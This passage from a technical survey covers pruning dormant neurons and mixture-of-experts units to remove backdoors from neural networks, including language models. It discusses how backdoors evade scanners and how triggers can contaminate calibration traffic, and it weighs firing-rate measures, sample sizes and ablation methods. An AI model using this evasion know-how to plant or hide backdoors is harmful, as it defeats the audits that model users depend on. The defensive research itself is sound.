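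The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method. Every version they tried weakened the backdoor, which fired on at most 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it. In the version that reached 48%, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. The researchers take the weakening as a sign that evasion destroys the backdoor, but an attacker might well settle for one that works about half the time.

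This method and pruning both assume that ordinary inputs do not activate the backdoor, and both fail if that assumption is wrong. The imitation can reveal more, however, because it compares whole patterns of activity. A backdoor that used an unusual combination of frequently active neurons could produce a high score even if each neuron fired a normal number of times.

Reported detection rates also tend to fall when other researchers run the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier scanners did worse on their models than the original papers had claimed. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of the memorised examples it depends on. A scan that finds nothing is therefore a poor reason to trust a model, and pruning is still worth considering afterwards. Scanning before pruning is still useful, because any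 trigger it finds can be used to check whether the pruning worked.

### Unused circuits and unused code

Chip designers had already tried deleting circuits that tests never use. A rogue designer can hide a small circuit in a processor and have it stay inactive until a particular value or series of instructions arrives. Even a modest processor has at least 2^655,872 possible states, so ordinary testing is very unlikely to activate the circuit. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum et al., 2010) proposed Unused Circuit Identification, which treats any circuit that the design's own tests never use as suspicious.

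The researchers first considered looking for lines of the circuit design that never ran during testing. They rejected this because an attacker can write a circuit in which every line runs and the malicious value still never reaches an output. Instead, they listed every pair of signals in which data flows from one to the other, simulated the tests, and struck out a pair as soon as its two values differed. If a pair survived all the tests, the circuitry between the two signals had done nothing more than a wire would, so they replaced it with one.

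The rejected idea is similar to using a neuron's firing rate, which shows whether the neuron was active, not whether its activity changed the answer. A neuron may fire on every clean input and contribute nothing, for instance because later weights cancel its output. Hicks and colleagues measured influence, which in a network would mean ablating neurons and checking how the output changes.

The researchers knew that their method would also remove legitimate circuits that the tests had missed. They therefore gave each new wire a check that raised an alarm whenever the missing circuit would have produced a different value. Software called an emulator then carried out the current instruction by another route, following the processor's published specification. The emulator took about a week to write and ran to 1,759 lines. On a working processor, the system blocked all three attacks that the researchers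 had built. The processor carried on normally after two of them. After the third, it kept raising the alarm and could not continue, but the system still kept the attacker out.

Three attacks that the defenders built themselves are weak evidence that the unused-circuit check works. In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues later built malicious circuits that passed both the ordinary tests and this check.

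Disuse is a clue to a hidden backdoor in neural networks, as it is in processors, but removed parts can't be replaced in the same way. A processor's specification defines what every instruction should do, so software can do the work of a removed circuit. If pruning removes a network's neurons for Icelandic grammar, there is no specification from which software could reproduce their output.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a defender could delete an expert and still be alerted when an input would have activated it. The router would keep scoring the deleted expert, and the defender would record each time it would have been chosen. Repeated selections might point to a backdoor trigger, or to legitimate traffic missing from the calibration sample. Either finding would recover some of the information lost by deleting the expert.

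Programmers have a similar practice called debloating. Global AppSec's *Quantifying the Security Benefits of Debloating Web Applications* (2019) defines it as removing dead code and features that a particular group of users does not need. Pruning a network is more like removing unneeded features than removing dead code, which can never run, because a dormant neuron might still fire on inputs that nobody has tested.

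Debloating should make software safer by leaving attackers less code to exploit. Attackers can break into a program by chaining together short fragments of its own code, known as gadgets, so researchers often counted gadgets before and after debloating and presented a lower count as better security. Brown and Pande (2019) argue in *Is Less Really More?* that a lower count does not necessarily mean better security. The count gives every gadget equal weight, but an attacker needs only enough of the right ones.

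A report that pruning removed 30% of a model's neurons does not show that it removed the backdoor. If even one working copy remains in the other 70%, the attacker can still use the backdoor.

Software engineers have not agreed on a better measure. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, found 30 different metrics in use and noted that some tools can require exhaustive test cases. People choosing calibration traffic face a similar problem.

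A mistaken deletion is easier to notice and undo in a program than in a neural network. A program that calls a deleted function will often stop with an error, and someone can put the function back. A network with a deleted neuron still produces an answer, possibly a worse one, with no sign that anything is missing. Engineers also deliberately set the boundaries of software functions and circuits, whereas training creates no such boundaries in a network.

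### Rebuilding the answer from ordinary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues remove backdoors without looking for them and without touching the model. They were responding to proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. Their starting point is an old trick for correcting a faulty program. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, choose a random number u and ask for

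P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

With n = 100, x = 30, y = 45 and u = 80, the inner answers should be 10 and 65, which add up to the correct 75. All three calls are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if P always returns the wrong answer when given 30 + 45 directly.

The same approach can work on a backdoored model. If the right answers follow a known pattern, a defender can work out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to random ordinary inputs. For a linear pattern, the defender draws a straight line through the suspicious input, picks two random points on it, and extrapolates from the model's answers at those points. Say the points lie at distances 9 and 10 from the suspicious input and the model answers 29 and 32. The slope is 3, so the answer at distance 0 is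 2. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter.

Small errors grow when the line is extended. If the model had answered 32.1 instead of 32, the result would have been 1.1 instead of 2. In the basic theorem, the growth is proportional to the number of input features, n. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the suspect model must be within δ/(20n) on most ordinary inputs. For 1,000 features and a tolerance of 1, it must be within 0.00005. However, the number of questions does not depend on n, and the method needs no fresh labelled data. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to polynomials, where errors grow much faster.

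Another method produces a whole clean model for patterns, such as shallow decision trees, that depend on a limited set of combinations of yes-or-no features. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data, so the attacker's choices barely affect the result.

Whatever the attacker did, the cleaned model is guaranteed to give essentially the same answers as a model drawn from a source the defender already trusts. Those answers may still be wrong, but the attacker did not choose them. The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can easily test. It also requires the true answers to come close to the assumed pattern, which the defender generally has to take on trust. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can meet their definition of security for every possible distribution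 of data, so some assumption of this sort is unavoidable.

Pruning offers no comparable guarantee and, unlike these methods, does not work on a model that the defender can only query. But the theorems do not apply to language models, because nobody knows a simple formula that approximates good English prose or secure code. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

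### Deciding in advance where a behaviour goes

Pruning has to guess which units hold the backdoor. A developer who controls training can instead arrange for an unwanted ability to form in a chosen place and delete that place afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of the network each piece of training data may change. They replace a layer's output a with

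m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the network's answer is unaffected. The gradient, however, is multiplied by m. Setting m to 0 for most neurons and 1 for a chosen few means that, at this layer, the example can train only the chosen few.

One experiment tried to remove a language model's ability to handle stories about forests and trees. The model had 28 million parameters and was trained on children's stories, a fifth of which were about forests and trees. The researchers added extra neurons, steered the learning from those stories towards them, deleted them, and repaired the model with a little more training.

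When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the ability more thoroughly than training a new model without the labelled stories, but it worsened performance on all other stories. When every forest story was labelled, leaving them out of training made the removal hardest to undo.

The advantage with partial labels comes from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful about forests, they also help with unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

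Deleting part of a model can at first hurt its ordinary ability more than the ability being targeted. In a test on a model with 700 million parameters, researchers steered 20 virology-related words into a small region and then deleted it. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 1.69 on dangerous biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text, which did much to make the removal selective, and then on two of the biology texts to see how easily the ability came back. After both rounds of training, its loss was still 0.18 above the starting point on biology but only 0.03 above it on general text.

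Gradient routing has to happen during training, so someone who has downloaded a finished model cannot use it. A developer worried about poisoned data could, but would need some idea of which data to route. The developer could route everything from an untrusted source into a region that can be deleted later, but deleting that region would also remove any useful knowledge from the source. Leaving the source out of training might work just as well.

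The separate experts in a language model may not provide such a region either. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with a design that gives forest stories their own expert and uses only one expert per layer at a time. They found no absorption in that design. When some forest stories lacked labels, the other expert also learned about forests, and deleting the forest expert did not remove the ability.

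## Counting how often each part of a model is used

The defender counts how often each unit fires on the calibration traffic to get its firing rate. The usage histogram shows the distribution of these rates, with the candidates for deletion at the left end, at or just above zero. Firing rates can differ by factors of thousands, so a logarithmic scale is practical, with a separate bar for units that never fired.

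Counting how often each part is used takes little equipment. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded neuron activity in models with up to 66 billion parameters on a single graphics processor by loading one layer at a time. It is harder to decide what counts as use and how much traffic is enough to measure it.

### Three measures for a neuron

Let a_i(t) be the activation of neuron i on input t, out of n inputs. Three simple measures are

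- the firing rate, (1/n) Σ_t 1[a_i(t) > 0], where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't
- the mean activation, (1/n) Σ_t a_i(t)
- the maximum activation, max_t a_i(t).

Ranking neurons by how often they activate can give a different order from ranking them by average output. Suppose that over 10,000 inputs, neuron A outputs 0.1 on 6,000 and zero on the rest, while neuron B outputs 20 on 100 and zero on the rest. Neuron A is active more often, but neuron B has the higher average output, 0.2 compared with 0.06.

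| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 60% | 1% |
| Mean activation | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Maximum activation | 0.1 | 20 |

A defender who starts with the lowest firing rate deletes B first, while one who starts with the lowest mean, as Liu and colleagues did, deletes A first. The mean equals the firing rate multiplied by the neuron's average strength when it fires, so a rare but strong neuron can have a higher mean than a common but weak one. A neuron that detects a trigger and occasionally fires on clean inputs might well resemble B.

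All three measures are zero for a ReLU neuron that never fires on the calibration traffic, so the choice between them matters only once the defender deletes neurons that sometimes fire.

The mean and the maximum also depend on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The neuron's mean activation becomes ten times higher, but its firing rate stays the same. Ranking neurons by mean activation can therefore give different results for two networks that behave identically.

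A defender must also choose what counts as one input. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) averages each neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of a prompt, leaving out the filler tokens that pad short prompts to a common length. The paper describes this as a compromise to save memory. Averaging makes the result depend on prompt length, because a single activation of 10 adds 1 to the average of a ten-token prompt but only 0.01 to that of a thousand-token prompt. Running totals over all tokens would avoid this and need less memory.

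### Neurons that are never quite off

"Never fires" has an exact meaning for ReLU neurons, but most current language models use a different design. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, found in the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral models. It computes

FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down,

where x is the input to the layer, the three W's are tables of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each neuron has two input sums, u from W_up and g from W_gate. Its value is u · SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). The second factor works as a gate, which is open when g is positive and closed otherwise.

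A closed gate still outputs a small negative value. SiLU(g) is about −0.28 at its lowest point and −0.03 at g = −5, and it approaches zero as g decreases further but never reaches it. If the defender counted every non-zero value as use, nearly every neuron would have a firing rate of 100%.

One solution is to count a value only if its size exceeds a cut-off τ. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) keeps values that meet the rule |x| > τ and skips the rest to save computation. Another solution is to count how often the gate is open. The two counts can differ. A neuron with g = −0.5 and u = 10 has a closed gate but a value of about −1.9, while one with g = 0.1 and u = 0.2 has an open gate but a value of only about 0.01.

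A cut-off on a neuron's raw value has the same scale problem as the mean, since larger weights in W_up can offset smaller ones in W_down. Multiplying the value by the length of the neuron's row in W_down solves this, because the product is the size of what the neuron adds to the model's running computation.

The combined effect of thousands of neurons may not be small, even if each one falls below a defender's cut-off for deletion. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) examined ten gated language models and found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. In these models, each layer tends to subtract part of what the previous layer added, and the small values that leaked through closed gates carried most or all of that response. When they trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the leak, the subtraction disappeared and the model's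 loss was 0.165 nats worse (nats are the usual unit of prediction error). Many of those gates would have opened on other tokens, so this doesn't show that permanently closed neurons matter.

Some recent models still produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU, and found that 92.7% of the activations in its feed-forward layers were zero. The neurons in those layers therefore fire on an average of 7.3% of tokens. This average alone doesn't show how many neurons are dormant, because every neuron could be firing on a different 7.3% of the tokens.

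### Counts of dead neurons

In the best-known count of dormant neurons in language models, Voita and colleagues (2023) ran Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, computer code, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

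Voita and colleagues point out that a dead neuron might be unable to fire at all, or might respond to a pattern too rare to have come up. Deleting a neuron that can't fire has no effect, but deleting one that responds to a rare pattern could remove a backdoor, or an ability needed once in a hundred million tokens. In a layer where 70% of the neurons have a count of zero, a backdoor of a few neurons would be a tiny part of what the defender deletes.

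Many of the neurons that did fire were specialized. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that detected particular tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. A neuron that detects a one-word trigger could look exactly like these. Other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. Those neurons would look dead if the calibration traffic contained only excerpts from the middle of longer texts, processed with their original position numbers.

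Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) report a newer count in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. They trained gated models with ReLU instead of SiLU and added a penalty on large activations so that fewer neurons would fire on each token. Over 30% of neurons stayed inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. In a model with 5,632 neurons per layer, the recommended penalty also reduced the average number that fired on each token from 911 to fewer than 30.

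The 30% and the 70% are hard to compare because the models and samples differ. A million tokens is also a short test. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead units over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, because rare features often appear dead in counts from a single batch. It studies a different kind of network, trained to break a language model's activity into recognisable features, but the 30% is still probably too high an estimate of how many neurons would stay silent over a longer run.

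### From router scores to counts

Experts are easier to count than gated neurons, because the router either selects an expert for a token or doesn't. For a token with internal representation h, a layer with E experts computes

1. a score for each expert, z = W_r h, where W_r is the router's table of weights
2. a probability for each expert, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)
3. the set T of the k experts with the highest probabilities
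4. a weight for each selected expert, w_i = p_i / Σ_{j in T} p_j
5. the output, Σ_{i in T} w_i · Expert_i(h).

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2. The probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The router selects the first two experts and divides their probabilities by their total, 0.88, to get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. Its firing rate is always 100%, so it can be left out of the histogram.

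A defender can count three things for each expert over n tokens:

- selections, (1/n) Σ_t 1[i in T]
- selections weighted by the router, (1/n) Σ_t 1[i in T] · w_i
- contribution to the output, (1/n) Σ_t 1[i in T] · w_i · ‖Expert_i(h)‖, where ‖…‖ is the length of the expert's output vector.

The first is the expert's firing rate, which Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) use in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* and call the "activation rate".

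These counts can also rank experts differently. Suppose the router selects expert A for 10% of tokens with a weight of 0.05, and A's output has length 1. It selects expert B for 1% of tokens with a weight of 0.6, and B's output has length 10. The router selects A ten times as often as B. Multiplying how often each expert is selected by its router weight gives almost equal values, 0.005 for A and 0.006 for B. Multiplying by output length as well gives 0.005 for A and 0.06 for B, so B contributes twelve times as much.

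None of the three measures shows how close an unselected expert came to being selected. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reports that in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, the top eight together receive only 18% of the probability on average, and the highest-scoring expert receives less than 5%. An expert that ranked ninth for every token would have a count of zero, but would be used as soon as the defender deleted one of the eight above it. Averaging each expert's probability over all tokens, including those for which it wasn't selected, would reveal such experts.

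### Load balancing

Without any correction, a router tends to neglect some of its experts. An expert that the router happens to favour early in training gets more practice, improves, and attracts still more tokens, while the rest learn little. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use. A common form, for a router that selects one expert per token, is

α · E · Σ_i f_i P_i,

where f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is its average probability, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts in perfectly even use, every f_i and P_i is 0.25 and the penalty is α. If one expert takes everything, the penalty is 4α.

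The penalty applies to averages over a batch of tokens, so the mix of text in the batch matters. In a batch that is half prose and half computer code, experts 1 and 2 could split the prose equally and experts 3 and 4 could do the same with the code. Each expert would then have a 25% share overall and the penalty would be at its minimum, but a defender who measured use only on prose would find experts 3 and 4 completely idle. Fayyaz and colleagues note that Qwen3's developers balance use over a very large batch to encourage this kind of specialisation.

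Real experts specialise less cleanly than this. Chen and Yao recorded the router's choices in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B over 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and code. If the router had used the experts equally, it would have selected each one about 15,700 times per domain. In both domains, the typical layer had no unused experts, and no layer had more than one. In a larger related model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the typical layer had one unused expert out of 512.

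Very few experts are completely idle, even within one domain, but use is far from even. In the smaller model, the less-used half of the experts received only 11% of the routing probability on Wikipedia text and 19% on code. An average expert in that half therefore received 22% and 37%, respectively, of what it would get if use were even. This is consistent with Cerebras's remark that expert use is often highly imbalanced, as long as rarely chosen experts are still chosen sometimes.

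The model also used different experts for Wikipedia text and code. Of the 64 most-used experts in each layer, only about 10 or 11 were the same for both domains, compared with the 16 expected by chance. The difference between the domains grew with depth and was thousands of times larger than sampling noise could explain.

Usage patterns differ between models, so a defender can't reuse one model's pruning threshold on another without first checking the second model's usage histogram. *MoE Lens* (2026) plots a histogram for each domain and marks the even share, which is the fraction of tokens each expert would receive if all were used equally. That share is 6/64, or 9.4%, for DeepSeekMoE and 4/60, or 6.7%, for Qwen 1.5 MoE. *What Gets Activated* (2026) found that only a minority of experts were used well above the even share in any domain. *DBES* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-0528 used its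 experts almost equally across very different tasks.

Load balancing can both help and hinder a defender. It pushes every expert into use during training, so an expert with a count of zero stands out, although the larger Qwen model has harmless ones. But if an expert started to specialise in poisoned examples, which are a tiny part of the training data, it would fall far below its even share of tokens, and the load-balancing penalty would push ordinary tokens towards it. A backdoor learned during balanced training may therefore end up in an expert that also processes ordinary inputs. Someone who alters a finished model doesn't have to keep the penalty, so an idle expert is a more plausible place for a backdoor added later.

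### How many tokens are enough

A count of zero doesn't prove that a unit's firing rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no firing in n independent tokens is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tokens without a firing, the defender can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10 million such tokens, the unit could still fire up to about 300 times a day in a service that processes a billion tokens a day.

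This limit applies to one unit chosen in advance. Someone who looks at thousands of units and picks out those with a count of zero will include some that have that count only by chance. If a model had 6,144 experts and each had a rate of exactly 3/n, about 307 of them would have a count of zero. To be 95% confident about all 6,144 at once, the defender has to raise the limit to ln(6,144/0.05)/n, or about 12/n.

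The same reasoning shows how much traffic it takes to see every unit that matters. Let N be the number of units, p the lowest firing rate the defender cares about, and δ the acceptable chance of missing any unit with at least that rate. The number of independent tokens needed is about

n = ln(N/δ) / p.

A model with 48 layers of 128 experts has 6,144 experts in total. The defender needs about 13,300 tokens to have at most a 1% chance of missing any expert that fires on at least 0.1% of tokens. The number of experts hardly affects this result. The model gpt-oss-120b, which has 4,608 experts according to Fayyaz and colleagues, would require about 13,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 30,720, would require about 14,900. The minimum firing rate matters far more. Lowering it to one token in a million raises the requirement for the 6,144-expert model to about 13.3 million tokens.

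These are small amounts of text, but the formula assumes that tokens are drawn independently, and tokens from the same document are not. Neurons for Icelandic activate repeatedly on a page of Icelandic but may never activate on a page of English. Cetin and colleagues observe that the neurons active at different tokens of one sequence tend to be strongly correlated. For this reason, Dam and Gopalakrishnan treat each document, not each token, as one observation when they calculate the uncertainty of their measurements.

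A calibration sample of 10 million tokens might consist of 5,000 documents with 2,000 tokens each. If a neuron never fires on this sample, we can cautiously conclude that it is used in fewer than 3/5,000, or 0.06%, of documents. Such a neuron could still be needed for plenty of legitimate inputs. For example, if one document in 3,000 is in Icelandic, there is a 19% chance that even a sample this large contains no Icelandic.

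Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this kind of clustering. If each document has m tokens and the correlation between two tokens of the same document is ρ, then n tokens are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example, a correlation of only 0.05 reduces 10 million tokens to about 99,000. The correlation differs from unit to unit. It is probably low for a neuron that detects a common punctuation mark, and high for one that handles a language or a subject.

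A defender who can process only a fixed number of tokens can get more independent evidence by taking 200 tokens from each of 50,000 documents than by taking longer extracts from fewer documents. But short extracts miss behaviour that appears only late in a long conversation. They also contain too many opening tokens. Cetin and colleagues found that far more neurons fire on the first few tokens of a sequence than on later ones. Mixing many short texts with some long ones reduces both problems.

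### Choosing the calibration traffic

Measuring expert use on more text from one domain doesn't make up for leaving out another domain. Chen and Yao ranked the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by their use on Wikipedia text and kept the top half in each layer. Those experts had carried only 38% of the routing probability on code, compared with 81% for the top half ranked by use on code. Of the 256 experts, 198 were in the top half for at least one of the two domains, so a defender who wants to protect both has few experts left to delete, and each further domain can only reduce that number.

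The defender's own traffic is the obvious choice for a model that will do one job. A hospital can measure usage on its own medical notes, and it may accept losing unrelated abilities such as writing poetry. Past traffic still leaves out rare events, such as an emergency or the end of the financial year, so the defender may need to add examples of these by hand. Public text is easier to obtain, but raw encyclopedia articles lack the instructions, conversation markers and tool outputs that a deployed assistant processes, so the units that handle these would look dormant.

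A sample from the model's supplier is the worst option. If the supplier planted the backdoor, the sample may contain the trigger, and even an honest supplier may have unknowingly passed on poisoned data.

An operator may already have usable counts, because software that spreads a large model's experts over many chips has to track which experts are busy to give them more computing power. These logs would cover far more traffic than a defender could process just to count usage. But they usually record only which experts were selected, and live traffic could include an attacker's own requests.

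If the sample contains the backdoor's trigger, the damage depends on the measure. Suppose one triggered document makes a backdoor neuron fire five times in 10 million tokens. A defender who deletes only neurons that never fire will keep this one. A defender who deletes neurons that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens will still remove it, because its rate is far below that threshold. A threshold above zero gives some protection against a contaminated sample, but it also deletes more legitimate units. It gives no protection if the trigger is common, as a date would be once that year arrives. The maximum activation is the most fragile measure, because a single strong activation is enough to make the neuron look important.

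Larger samples give a more accurate count of how often the units used for normal behavior are active, but they are also more likely to contain the backdoor's trigger. If one document in 100,000 contains the trigger, the chance of including at least one such document is about 5% in a sample of 5,000 documents and about 95% in a sample of 300,000.

It helps to keep separate counts for each source and period instead of one total. If all of a unit's firings come from three documents, the defender can read them and may find either a neglected subject or the trigger. Separate counts also allow comparisons. Fayyaz and colleagues subtract an expert's firing rate on one set of inputs from its rate on another. In one experiment, they gave a model the same questions with and without a supporting document and counted only the question's tokens, so that the document's words didn't affect the result. A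 defender who suspects that a phrase is the trigger could do the same with ordinary prompts, adding the phrase to one copy of each and counting only the tokens that both copies share.

### Counting connections instead of neurons

None of these counts would reveal a backdoor that uses often-used neurons in an unusual combination, but counting how often connections are used might. Researchers at Anthropic broke down the activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and examined the connections between them. Many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they linked never appeared together.

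Turner, Wu and Batson studied such connections more closely in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They rewrote a single-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as a network of about 331 million direct connections between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens. They then estimated how much each connection affected the model's predictions over roughly 537 million tokens. About 16 million connections, or 5%, had no effect.

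The remaining connections did not divide into used and unused groups. Among the connections examined from one token, effect sizes varied by a factor of 10 billion, with no gap in the range. Removing the 70% of all connections with the smallest effects raised the model's loss from 3.38 nats by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Any line a defender drew between dormant and active connections would therefore be arbitrary.

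Most unused connections probably arise by accident. A model has to store many features in a limited space, so strengthening one connection can create others that serve no purpose. For example, the small model had a strong connection from the token "IN" to the ending "utions", although "utions" never followed "IN" in its training data. Someone looking for a backdoor among unused connections would have to sort through millions of these by-products.

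Counting pairs of features also requires a much larger sample. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 10,000, they will coincide by chance about once in 100 million tokens. The defender should therefore expect a count of zero over 10 million tokens, whether or not the connection is harmless.

Some connections keep a feature switched off. A simple count of how often two features are active together misses these connections, because the suppressed feature never activates. Turner and colleagues accounted for this by calculating what the feature would have done without the connection. Their method is a better measure of use, but a defender can't delete the individual connections. Each of the 331 million connections is a product of weights that many others share, so no change to the original model removes just one.

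## Choosing what to delete, removing it and repairing the model

After ranking the units by firing rate, the defender must decide how many to delete, what the model should do when an input would have used a deleted part, and how to repair the damage. Most of the measurements come from work on model compression. Compression engineers also try to protect parts that are rarely used but important to the model's performance, and a backdoor can look like one of those parts.

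### Where to stop

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, which deletes every unit that fires on fewer than, say, one input in 2,000. A fixed-share rule deletes the same fraction of units from every layer, starting with the least used. Step-by-step pruning, which Liu and colleagues used, continues until accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by a set amount.

The rules can give different results even on a tiny network. The invented numbers below describe a ten-unit layer in a traffic sign classifier that has 95.0% accuracy before pruning.

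| Unit | Firing rate on clean inputs | Accuracy after deleting this unit and all those above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 94.8% |
| 6 | 3% | 94.3% |
| 7 | 9% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 22% | 88.0% |
| 9 | 41% | 71.5% |
| 10 | 64% | 10.0% |

A threshold of 0.05% deletes units 1 to 3. Deleting half the units removes units 1 to 5. A limit of one percentage point on lost accuracy deletes units 1 to 6, because deleting unit 7 as well would lower accuracy below 94.0%.

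Suppose unit 5 carries the backdoor and unit 2 responds to a rare road sign. The threshold rule leaves the backdoor in place, while the other two rules remove it. All three delete unit 2, but test accuracy doesn't change because the test set contains no such sign. If unit 7 carried the backdoor instead, none of the three rules would remove it.

The defender can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, so they can't tell that deleting unit 5 removed the backdoor. Step-by-step pruning therefore continues to unit 6, which lowers accuracy by another half a point. It usually uses most of its accuracy budget, whether or not the model ever had a backdoor. The budget also limits only the total loss on the test pictures, so the damage can be concentrated in one kind of sign. On 1,000 test pictures, a one-point loss is ten pictures, and all ten could show the same kind of sign.

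Papers on shrinking models mostly remove the same share of every layer. *REAP the Experts* removes a quarter or a half of the experts in each layer. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) also keeps the same number in every layer and leaves varying that number by layer to future work. This approach is poorly suited to removing backdoors because dead neurons can be spread unevenly across layers. In the OPT models that Voita and colleagues examined, all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Deleting a quarter of every layer would leave most of the dead neurons in the layers that have the most of them, and would remove working neurons from later layers.

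Testing a large language model after every deletion takes too long, so a defender would delete units in batches. Measuring firing rates again between batches is worthwhile because each deletion changes the inputs to later layers, so rates measured on the original model gradually become outdated.

### Taking out a neuron

Setting a neuron's output to zero has the same effect on the model's answers as deleting its weights. The neuron adds v · a to the next layer, where a is its output and v is its outgoing weights, so it adds nothing once a is zero. Zeroing is easy to undo, so it is better for experiments. Deleting the weights saves memory and prevents anyone from switching the neuron back on later.

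The defender can also replace the neuron's output with its mean on the calibration traffic, μ. The neuron then adds a fixed amount, vμ, to the next layer, so the defender can change that layer's constant from b to b + vμ and delete the neuron. The two methods differ only when μ is not zero, so they are identical for a ReLU neuron that never fired on the calibration traffic.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the outputs of randomly chosen attention-head neurons in four models and measured how often each model still gave the right answer. They compared replacing the outputs with zero, the mean, the neuron's most common value (the "peak"), and values recorded while the model processed random inputs.

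The language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of the attention neurons replaced, its accuracy fell to 51.3% using the peak, 49.7% using the mean and 48.0% using zero. Using values from random inputs reduced it to between 17.9% and 27.0%. In an image classifier, the peak, the mean and zero gave results too close to separate. With 90% of the neurons replaced, no method kept accuracy above 13% in any of the four models.

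Pochinkov and colleagues chose neurons at random, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to the effect of deleting dormant ones, but the ranking of methods is more useful. A fixed value close to the neuron's usual output tends to do the least harm, probably because later layers then receive inputs close to their usual ones. Any fixed value also stops the neuron from passing on a trigger, so a defender can choose the least harmful one without losing protection.

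### Taking out an expert

Deleting an expert also changes how the remaining experts are used, because the router still has to choose k experts for every token and takes the next one in its ranking. In the earlier example, four experts had scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router chose the first two with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without expert 1, it chooses experts 2 and 3 with the same two weights. Expert 2's weight therefore rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and expert 3 processes a token that would not otherwise have reached it.

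If expert 1 carried a backdoor, the model therefore sends a triggered token through experts 2 and 3 instead of blocking it, and answers as usual. That should defeat a backdoor that existed only in expert 1, but it may not defeat one that the attacker copied into expert 3 or one that several experts learned from the same poisoned documents.

To avoid rerouting, a defender can keep the deleted expert's place in the ranking and have the layer add nothing when the router picks it. Another method, MoNE, instead adds the deleted expert's average output on the calibration traffic, so a triggered token gets the same constant as any other token sent to that expert. But the most suspicious experts, which no calibration token reached, have no average, so their constant can only be zero.

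Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, deleted the same experts each time and varied only what happened when the router wanted one of them. With half of the experts gone, the average score on nine tests was

| Model | Unpruned | Constant output | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 66.8% | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.2% | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| Moonlight | 71.5% | 60.2% | 60.1% |

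Neither method is better in every case, and the difference between them is much smaller than the damage both leave. A defender who deletes far fewer experts could reasonably accept the small drawback of using a constant to keep triggered tokens away from the other experts.

Rerouting also involves a detail that is easy to get wrong. Some models divide the chosen experts' probabilities by their total, as in the example above. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use the probabilities as they are. If the defender simply removes a deleted expert from such a router's list, the remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so each one grows by a factor of

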